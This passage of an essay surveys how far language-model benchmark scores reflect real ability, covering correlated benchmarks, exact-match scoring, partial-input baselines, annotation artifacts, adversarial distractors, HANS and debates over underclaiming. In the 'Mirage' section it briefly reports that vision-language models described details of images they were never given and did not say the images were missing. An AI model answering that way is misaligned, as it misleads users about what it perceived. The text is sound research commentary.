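Defenders of benchmarks have a strong piece of evidence on their side, which is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis. It finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models, and reports the share captured. If K benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, with r at least 0, the share is

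[1 + (K − 1) r] / K.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. It found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks and a first component that captured 79.4% of the variation. That component would capture about 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated, and about 81% if they all correlated with each other at 0.79.

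Other collections give similar figures. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a share of nearly 80% for 77 open models, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found 75% across eight tests in Danish. In people, the corresponding share on batteries of cognitive tests is typically 40 to 60%.

These results rule out the most dismissive view of benchmarks, that each score reflects only the quirks of its own dataset. Learning to associate "not" with contradiction, for example, doesn't help a model on a Danish citizenship test. Zhu also looked at four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and predicted scores on each from a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks. That average accounted for 77% of the variation.

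But a common factor does not show why scores rise together. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to be larger and better trained. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after he removed the trend over time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in another large set of results is mostly a proxy for model size. The improvement can still be real, because larger and newer models may well be more capable in general. But the factor could be a summary of many separate improvements rather than a single ability that causes them all. Psychologists have debated the same two interpretations of human test scores for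 a century.

Krakauer lists other possible causes, including overlapping training text and developers' efforts to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. He also reports that the common factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks before reasoning models arrived and 64% afterward, but the later figure comes from only four models.

A common factor also doesn't show that scores are accurate. If contamination added ten points to every model's score on a benchmark, its correlations with other benchmarks would not change. Zhu mentions an index built from benchmark scores. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination left its ranking of models almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year. Hardt likewise observed that rankings on ImageNet held up better than accuracy figures.

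The factor also doesn't measure abilities that no benchmark covers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It presented this partly as a criticism, since it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A good benchmark is therefore a fairly good guide to results on other benchmarks, more so than the museum analogy would suggest. It remains unresolved whether it is also a good guide to general ability, and studies of work are needed to establish whether it predicts useful work.

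### Sudden gains and the scoring rule

The way a test awards points has little effect on correlations among scores, but it can greatly change the shape of a progress curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero through several model sizes and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule can produce such a jump while the models improve smoothly.

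A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that an answer is k tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p. Under exact-match scoring, the answer earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of that is

p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

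| Per-token accuracy, p | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, k = 5 | Exact match, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the model could barely do the task until p reached 0.8 and then mastered it very quickly. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5 and k = 10, a model would probably get none of 100 questions right and score zero, even though its true accuracy is above zero.

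Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but their experiments fit the pattern. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, the improvement was smooth. They then looked at abilities that other researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these had appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or an all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. They also created a sudden jump in small image models by choosing a strict enough rule. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used one such rule, exact match, for at least part of the scoring.

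The paper acknowledges that it does not rule out sudden gains. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is a wrong transfer, so a user who needs correct transfers would see a model go from useless to useful over a narrow range of p. A smooth measure would help forecast that change but would not make it less important.

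The argument is about the shape of progress, not its size. When the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, exact match on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%, and the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The model is much better by both measures. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, "With bigger models, you get better performance." People misread the paper when they cite it as evidence that the gains themselves were a mirage.

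If anything, the result counts against claims that models cannot do something. A score of zero under exact match, or a handful of failures, may hide an ability that is already growing. A model that added three and five correctly 20% of the time would still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. With a larger test set, Schaeffer and colleagues found above-chance accuracy on both arithmetic tasks in every model they tried. The smallest had 350 million parameters, less than half as many as the GPT-2 model that Bender and Koller had used, though it had the advantage of two worked examples in its prompt.

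## Tests that hide part of the question

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that systems can score zero on a test even while the ability it measures is already growing. Researchers use partial-input tests to check for the opposite error, a high score that a system could have earned without the ability.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers delete a chosen part of each item in the training and test sets, train a model from scratch on the shortened training items, and score it on the shortened test items. A score well above chance means the remaining text gives away some of the answers. With recent models, researchers often skip the training and prompt an existing model with the shortened items.

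Chance needs some care. If one answer is more common than the others, a system can beat random guessing by always choosing it, so a partial-input score has to beat that majority score instead. Lucky guesses also distort comparisons between the shortened and the full items. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this in tests that hide an image by computing

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

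where a_blind is accuracy without the image, a_image is accuracy with it, and c is chance. A small vision-language model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on one benchmark, BLINK, when it could not see the images, and 85% on another, MathVerse. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

### Inference with the premise hidden

In natural language inference, a program must judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer should depend on both sentences, but two research groups showed in 2018 that a program could often find it from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that relies only on which words and pairs of adjacent words a text contains. Given only the hypothesis, fastText scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the main MultiNLI test set. Always choosing the most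 common answer would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%, respectively.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network called InferSent on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it scored higher than always guessing the most common label would.

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
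| MultiNLI (development set) | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the network did no better than the majority score. Its biggest gains over that score were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written to order. For SNLI, each worker saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers found quick ways to write these. For the true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or a guitar into an instrument. For the one that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. For the false one, they used a negation or wrote that the person was asleep, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity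 in a photograph. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment.

Some hypotheses can be judged without the premise by using real knowledge. For instance, some questions in the SPR dataset are about whether a participant in an event was sentient, and the network correctly answered yes for experts and no for a campaign. On SPR, it outscored the best published system that read both sentences, which got 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from exploiting workers' habits, but it still means that many SPR items do not test inference from a premise.

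### How one word reveals the answer

One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker wrote this false hypothesis for it: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Someone who saw only the hypothesis could not know whether the woman was selling anything. But Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly each word w predicts each label l:

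p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

In their counts, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, so it scored 1. The word "no" scored 0.84, while an uninformative word would score about a third. A program that has learned to link negation with contradiction will therefore get the bamboo item right without any information about the scene.

If the premise instead said that the woman was giving her sticks away, the same hypothesis would be true, but the program would still label it a contradiction. An ordinary SNLI test set contains too few items like this to cancel out the points the program gains from the shortcut.

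### Reading comprehension without the passage or the question

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran similar tests on reading benchmarks. They kept the models the same and hid the passage by replacing it with random text that had the possible answers scattered through it. To hide the question, they replaced it with a random one.

| Benchmark | Both parts | Question only | Passage only | Approximate chance |
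|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 10% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 10% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 29% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 4% |
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | near 0 |

The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. For prepositions, a model did slightly better without the story than with it, though this row of the table comes from a weaker model than the row above. Who-did-What asks for a name missing from a news sentence, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models had memorized facts about the people in the news. The CNN benchmark replaces names with arbitrary labels, which may explain why hiding part of the question lowered scores more on that benchmark.

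They also tested bAbI, a set of 20 simple tasks with machine-written stories. On 14 of them, a model that saw only the story was right more than half the time. On one task, a model that saw only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for a model that saw both.

SQuAD did best on this test, since a model almost never succeeded without the passage and rarely without the question. The test therefore gives no reason to think that BERT's high score was inflated. Other artifacts could still have inflated it, and researchers had already found that adding a misleading sentence to the passage made top SQuAD systems fail.

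### What happened on the "hard" items

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* also used its fastText classifier to divide the test items into an Easy subset, which the classifier got right from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard subset containing the rest. The researchers then tested three of the strongest models of the time on both subsets, using the complete items. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones. Its corresponding scores on MultiNLI were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

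*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* concludes that researchers had overestimated the success of inference models. The drop on the Hard subset supports that conclusion but does not measure the overestimate exactly, because Hard items may be more difficult for other reasons. Human scores on the two subsets would be needed to tell. The Hard subset consists entirely of items that fastText got wrong, so a system that copied fastText would score zero on it. DIIN still scored 72.7%, so it must have been using the premise a great deal.

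Filtering a dataset this way can create new artifacts. If its makers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead. The paper therefore suggests balancing such words across the labels rather than deleting the items.

### What a model could exploit and what it does

A model trained on partial inputs has to use artifacts, but one trained on whole items might learn to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. They took items that a simpler model had solved, in many cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different answer. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts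 a caption about a girl walking an ox through a green field. They replaced the caption with one about a girl on an ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set. On the 300 edited items, it averaged 73%, whereas a word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16%. So RoBERTa was mostly using the premise, even though it had trained on a dataset full of artifacts. However, it scored only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not prove it. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and found that some models given the full input still rely on such artifacts, depending on the task and the data.

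Low partial-input scores can mislead too. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together gave the answer. Neither word revealed anything alone, so a test that hid either sentence would not detect the flaw, but a model that saw both sentences could get a perfect score without understanding them.

They found a subtler case in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction" because people in SNLI captions tend to smile at cameras, although a camera does not logically rule out crying.

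This is a problem for anyone who uses partial-input tests to certify a dataset. SWAG, a benchmark about what happens next in a scene, used wrong answers chosen to fool an ensemble of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that was given the full items, then solved the benchmark easily.

### Multiple choice without the question

A model may also be able to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question because the correct option looks different from the wrong ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

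| Benchmark | Options only | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to improve on older ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and the small model apparently learned to recognize them. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. The cleanup lowered the scores of models prompted with the options alone, but a model trained on the options scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

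These figures show what a model can learn to exploit, not what ordinary models do. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options, having the model write its own answer, and asking a second model whether it matches the reference answer. On a set of hard math problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based check of the written answers was 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26. Switching to written answers also changed the ranking of several models. Hardt, who had pointed out how stable rankings were in the ImageNet years, co-wrote the paper.

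Strong reasoning models need no special training to beat chance when the question is hidden. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI), compared with about 25% by chance.

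The models' written reasoning suggests that some of this success took skill. Sometimes a model used a crude rule, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right ARC option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. Balepur and colleagues argue that partial-input success is therefore not always a flaw. That is a fair defense of the models if their written reasoning reflects how they chose and they had not memorized the questions. It is a weaker defense of the benchmark, because a test of science knowledge should not also reward skill at reconstructing questions.

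Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that models also scored well above chance on reading tests when given little or none of the passage, by using knowledge of the world. A well-informed person could do the same, but neither score would be a good measure of reading comprehension.

### Images that the model never saw

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reported results for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six image and video benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. They rarely mentioned that the images were missing, and often described details of images they had not been given.

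Correcting for chance lowers these percentages. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its raw accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores shows that the model kept 57% of its accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Without ever receiving an image, the model beat every leading multimodal model they tested on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

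Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that at least one of the models being compared can answer without the image. This left only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4% on those. The drop exaggerates how much the original score was inflated. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would delete about half of a flawless benchmark. The 15.4% score is also below chance, which suggests that the wording of the remaining questions misleads GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues themselves warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

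In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a better-controlled filter on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video. They removed the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to predict from patterns in the text. The gap between one fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4.

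The same researchers found a way to separate artifacts from knowledge. They trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's own test questions, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, so the questions contained learnable patterns. For example, more than half the answers to counting questions were "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, training barely changed the score. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by using knowledge from its original training.

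None of these experiments shows whether a model uses the image when it has one. To test that, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question but swapped the X-ray for another patient's, much as Srikanth and Rudinger had rewritten premises. Their paper, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One multimodal model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever the image showed. Three others used the image, but not reliably: they changed about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and about a quarter when it called for the same one. A text-only model scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two of the five multimodal models, although always answering no would have scored 52.0%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored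 between 50% and 73%.

Training helps explain why some of these models neglect the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference in their average training error is I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training provides almost no incentive to use the image. The researchers then trained models to refuse blank and mismatched images. Across 15 training runs, the share of such images that the models treated as real evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. One model also began refusing between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending on the run.

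### Whether better models make the criticism obsolete

Skeptics were right that scores on these datasets were inflated, and better models can make the problem worse because they make better use of the remaining clues. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove questions that earlier text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 829 of its 1,730 questions right without the images. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks in November 2026. Given only the four options, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions, and models with higher ordinary scores tended to reconstruct more. All the models did worse when they had to answer without options. Smaller models lost more than larger ones, so the usual scores had understated the gap between them.

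Similar flaws have appeared in benchmarks for newer tasks. In some, a model must find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a job went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that replaying the attempt could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on the agent benchmark τ-bench. For the rest, the official answer follows a labeling convention and is usually the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step can therefore score very well without using any information about what the agent did.

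The stronger suggestion, that models trained on flawed data cannot learn the real task, has fared badly. Srikanth and Rudinger had evidence against it by 2022, and models have since made real gains on newer benchmarks that are hard to answer from only part of the input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions, without multiple-choice options, about what people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car will fit into a parking space. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, compared with 30.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.1% for people. Astra scored only 6.6% when the researchers withheld the pictures and videos, so its gains on this test can't come from the wording of the questions alone.

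## Tests that add distractors or break a shortcut

A partial-input test shows what a model could exploit, but not what it does with the whole item. A perturbed test can show whether the model relies on a suspected shortcut. If the shortcut leads to a wrong answer on the changed item while the right answer stays clear to a person, a model that relies on the shortcut will make a predictable mistake.

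### A misleading sentence in the passage

SQuAD looked sound when Kaushik and Lipton hid the passage or the question, since models needed both. But a model could need both and still do something much simpler than reading, such as finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this by adding a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it.

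One passage mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

A program drafted the distractor sentences. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and other words with their opposites, inserted a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar and rejected sentences that contradicted the true answer. In the main test, the program tried up to five versions on each model and kept the most damaging one. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The four models that Jia and Liang studied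 most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence.

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from counting only the worst of several attempts. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, falling to 89.2, while the 16 models lost about 29 points on average, a gap too large for difficulty alone to explain.

Jia and Liang also trained one model on passages that contained such sentences. Its score on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake names.

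### Three rules about shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a similar shortcut in natural language inference. They suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. This rule usually gives the right answer on MultiNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that break it. To separate the rule from real inference, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs on which the rule is right half the time. HANS covers three versions of the rule that differ in strictness.

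| What the model assumes is entailed | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | BERT's accuracy when the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

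BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that benchmark's own test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it answered "entailment" almost every time. It scored at least 95% on the items where each rule gives the right answer, but it was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in changing "the doctor saw the lawyer" to "the lawyer saw the doctor".

HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three annotators with training in linguistics scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well when the rule gave the right answer (75%) and when it gave the wrong one (77%), while the models' errors were almost all in cases where it gave the wrong one. This difference makes HANS unusually good evidence that the models used a shortcut.

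McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored 100% on HANS. BERT might have memorized the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the training data. It then did very well on several unfamiliar types but got every passive sentence wrong when all the passives in its training data had the opposite answer. BERT's architecture could therefore learn to avoid the shortcut, but not reliably from such a narrow set of examples.

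### Arguments and the word "not"

The argument test that Mitchell and Krakauer cited came from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019). Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two statements, and the system must pick the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

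BERT scored 77% in its best run, only about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task requires knowledge of the world that its 1,210 training examples do not supply. They found that "not" appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of items, and that picking that statement was right 61% of the time. In the test set, that choice was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues too. A version of BERT that saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, reached 71% in its best run.

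Niven and Kao removed these clues by adding a second copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the statement that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right choice. Every word in the statements then appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the model they trained, although they give no human score for the altered items. Their result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from a larger dataset without the clues.

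All three studies were right in their narrow claim that these models relied on shortcuts and so had inflated scores. In each study, the models' accuracy collapsed when a particular clue stopped working.

### Small edits by experts

Jia and Liang, McCoy and colleagues, and Niven and Kao each began by suspecting a particular shortcut. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that does not require such a suspicion. Experts on a dataset make small edits to its test items, usually so that the right answer changes, without checking which edits fool a model. Each original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

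One dataset tests whether a program can work out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks. Experts changed that phrase to "with great urgency", which describes the demanding. The program they tested got both versions of a sentence right only 17.3% of the time, because it mostly made the same choice whatever the phrase contained.

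Models did worse on the edited items in all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The experts also took four of the tests, skipping any items they had edited. On movie reviews, BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people's scores barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a test of whom or what a passage refers to, the model lost 15.1 points and people lost 6.8, so harder questions may explain nearly half of the model's drop. Gardner and colleagues add that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has mastered the task, since experts cannot write every possible edit.

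### Bowman's reply

Samuel Bowman, lead author of the SNLI paper, accepted these findings but objected to how researchers used them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argues that much of the field was describing current systems as less capable than they were. When researchers kept citing a valid result about an old model, it could turn into a false claim about new ones.

The main example is Jia and Liang's test. Bowman compared one of the strongest models they had studied with two later models that other researchers had tested on the same data.

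| F1 score on | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Passages with one random sentence added | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Passages with the most damaging sentence added | 39 | 64 | 69 |

On the hardest version, the distance from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, who had co-written the HANS study, still cited Jia and Liang to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

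Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed pretrained language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers have good reasons to use a familiar model, but a reader of this literature will compare the newest systems' successes with older systems' failures. This imbalance tends to persist because developers retest successes on each new generation of models, while few people retest failures.

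Some papers also made systems look weaker than they were by citing Bender and Koller's argument about meaning as if it showed how well particular models perform. Others did so by quoting low scores on tests that kept only the questions a particular model had got wrong. Such a test guarantees a low score for that model and others like it, whatever their ability. Jia and Liang's main test has a milder form of this problem, because it uses whichever added sentence produces each model's worst answer.

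Bowman thinks that understating systems' abilities can backfire, though it might seem safe and some researchers may hope it will discourage harmful uses. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers will also prepare poorly for powerful systems if they believe progress is an illusion. Bowman does not excuse hype, and proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

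This is a strong objection to careless citation, but it does not show that the failures had ended. Adding a single random sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 points for the people in Jia and Liang's study. Ten papers are also a small sample, and Bowman knew of no results on that test from models newer than 2019.

Researchers still study BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts automatically, reports that a fine-tuned BERT scored 52% on HANS and 9.5% on the items where the word-overlap rule misleads. These figures are useful for testing the method, but they aren't evidence about the language models people were using in 2026.

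### Later models on HANS

Larger models did better on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no worked examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. GPT-2 stayed near chance with or without examples. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% with no examples, and cite an earlier result of 75% for GPT-3.5. The BERT model they fine-tuned scored 52%.

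The rules mislead on half of the items in HANS. To score 82% overall, GPT-4o must have got at least 64% of those items right, even if it made no mistakes on the rest. BERT averaged 12% on them. GPT-4o's overall score is also above the 76% that crowd workers got on their sample, though well below the linguists' 97%.

The same study showed that a model can score higher on HANS by rejecting entailment more often, without getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%. But its score on MultiNLI fell from 91% to 75%, because the diagrams made it more likely to reject any entailment.

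Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the progress. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four other inference benchmarks. The models did poorly on most of them without worked examples and much better with even one. The researchers found almost no overlap between HANS and the training data of two Llama-style models they had built themselves. The worked examples may still have helped by hinting that shared words were a poor guide to the answer, which has little to do with inference. The researchers also read 40 of the largest Llama model's MultiNLI answers that had been marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one.

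In 2023, results depended heavily on which model a researcher chose. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) used inferences so easy that people scored 98%. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 84% and 100%, while no other model got above 53%. Small models can still fail years later. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a HANS score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

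Some models also avoid calling an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, a shortcut that often misleads people. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on short formal arguments. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The leading models' judgments matched the believability of the conclusion only about as often as chance would predict, as expected if they were judging the argument's form. The weakest models seemed to rely more on believability.

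These results contradict any reading of HANS as evidence that language models would always mistake shared words for entailment. McCoy and colleagues had not made that prediction, and their retraining experiment was early evidence against it.

### Distracting text

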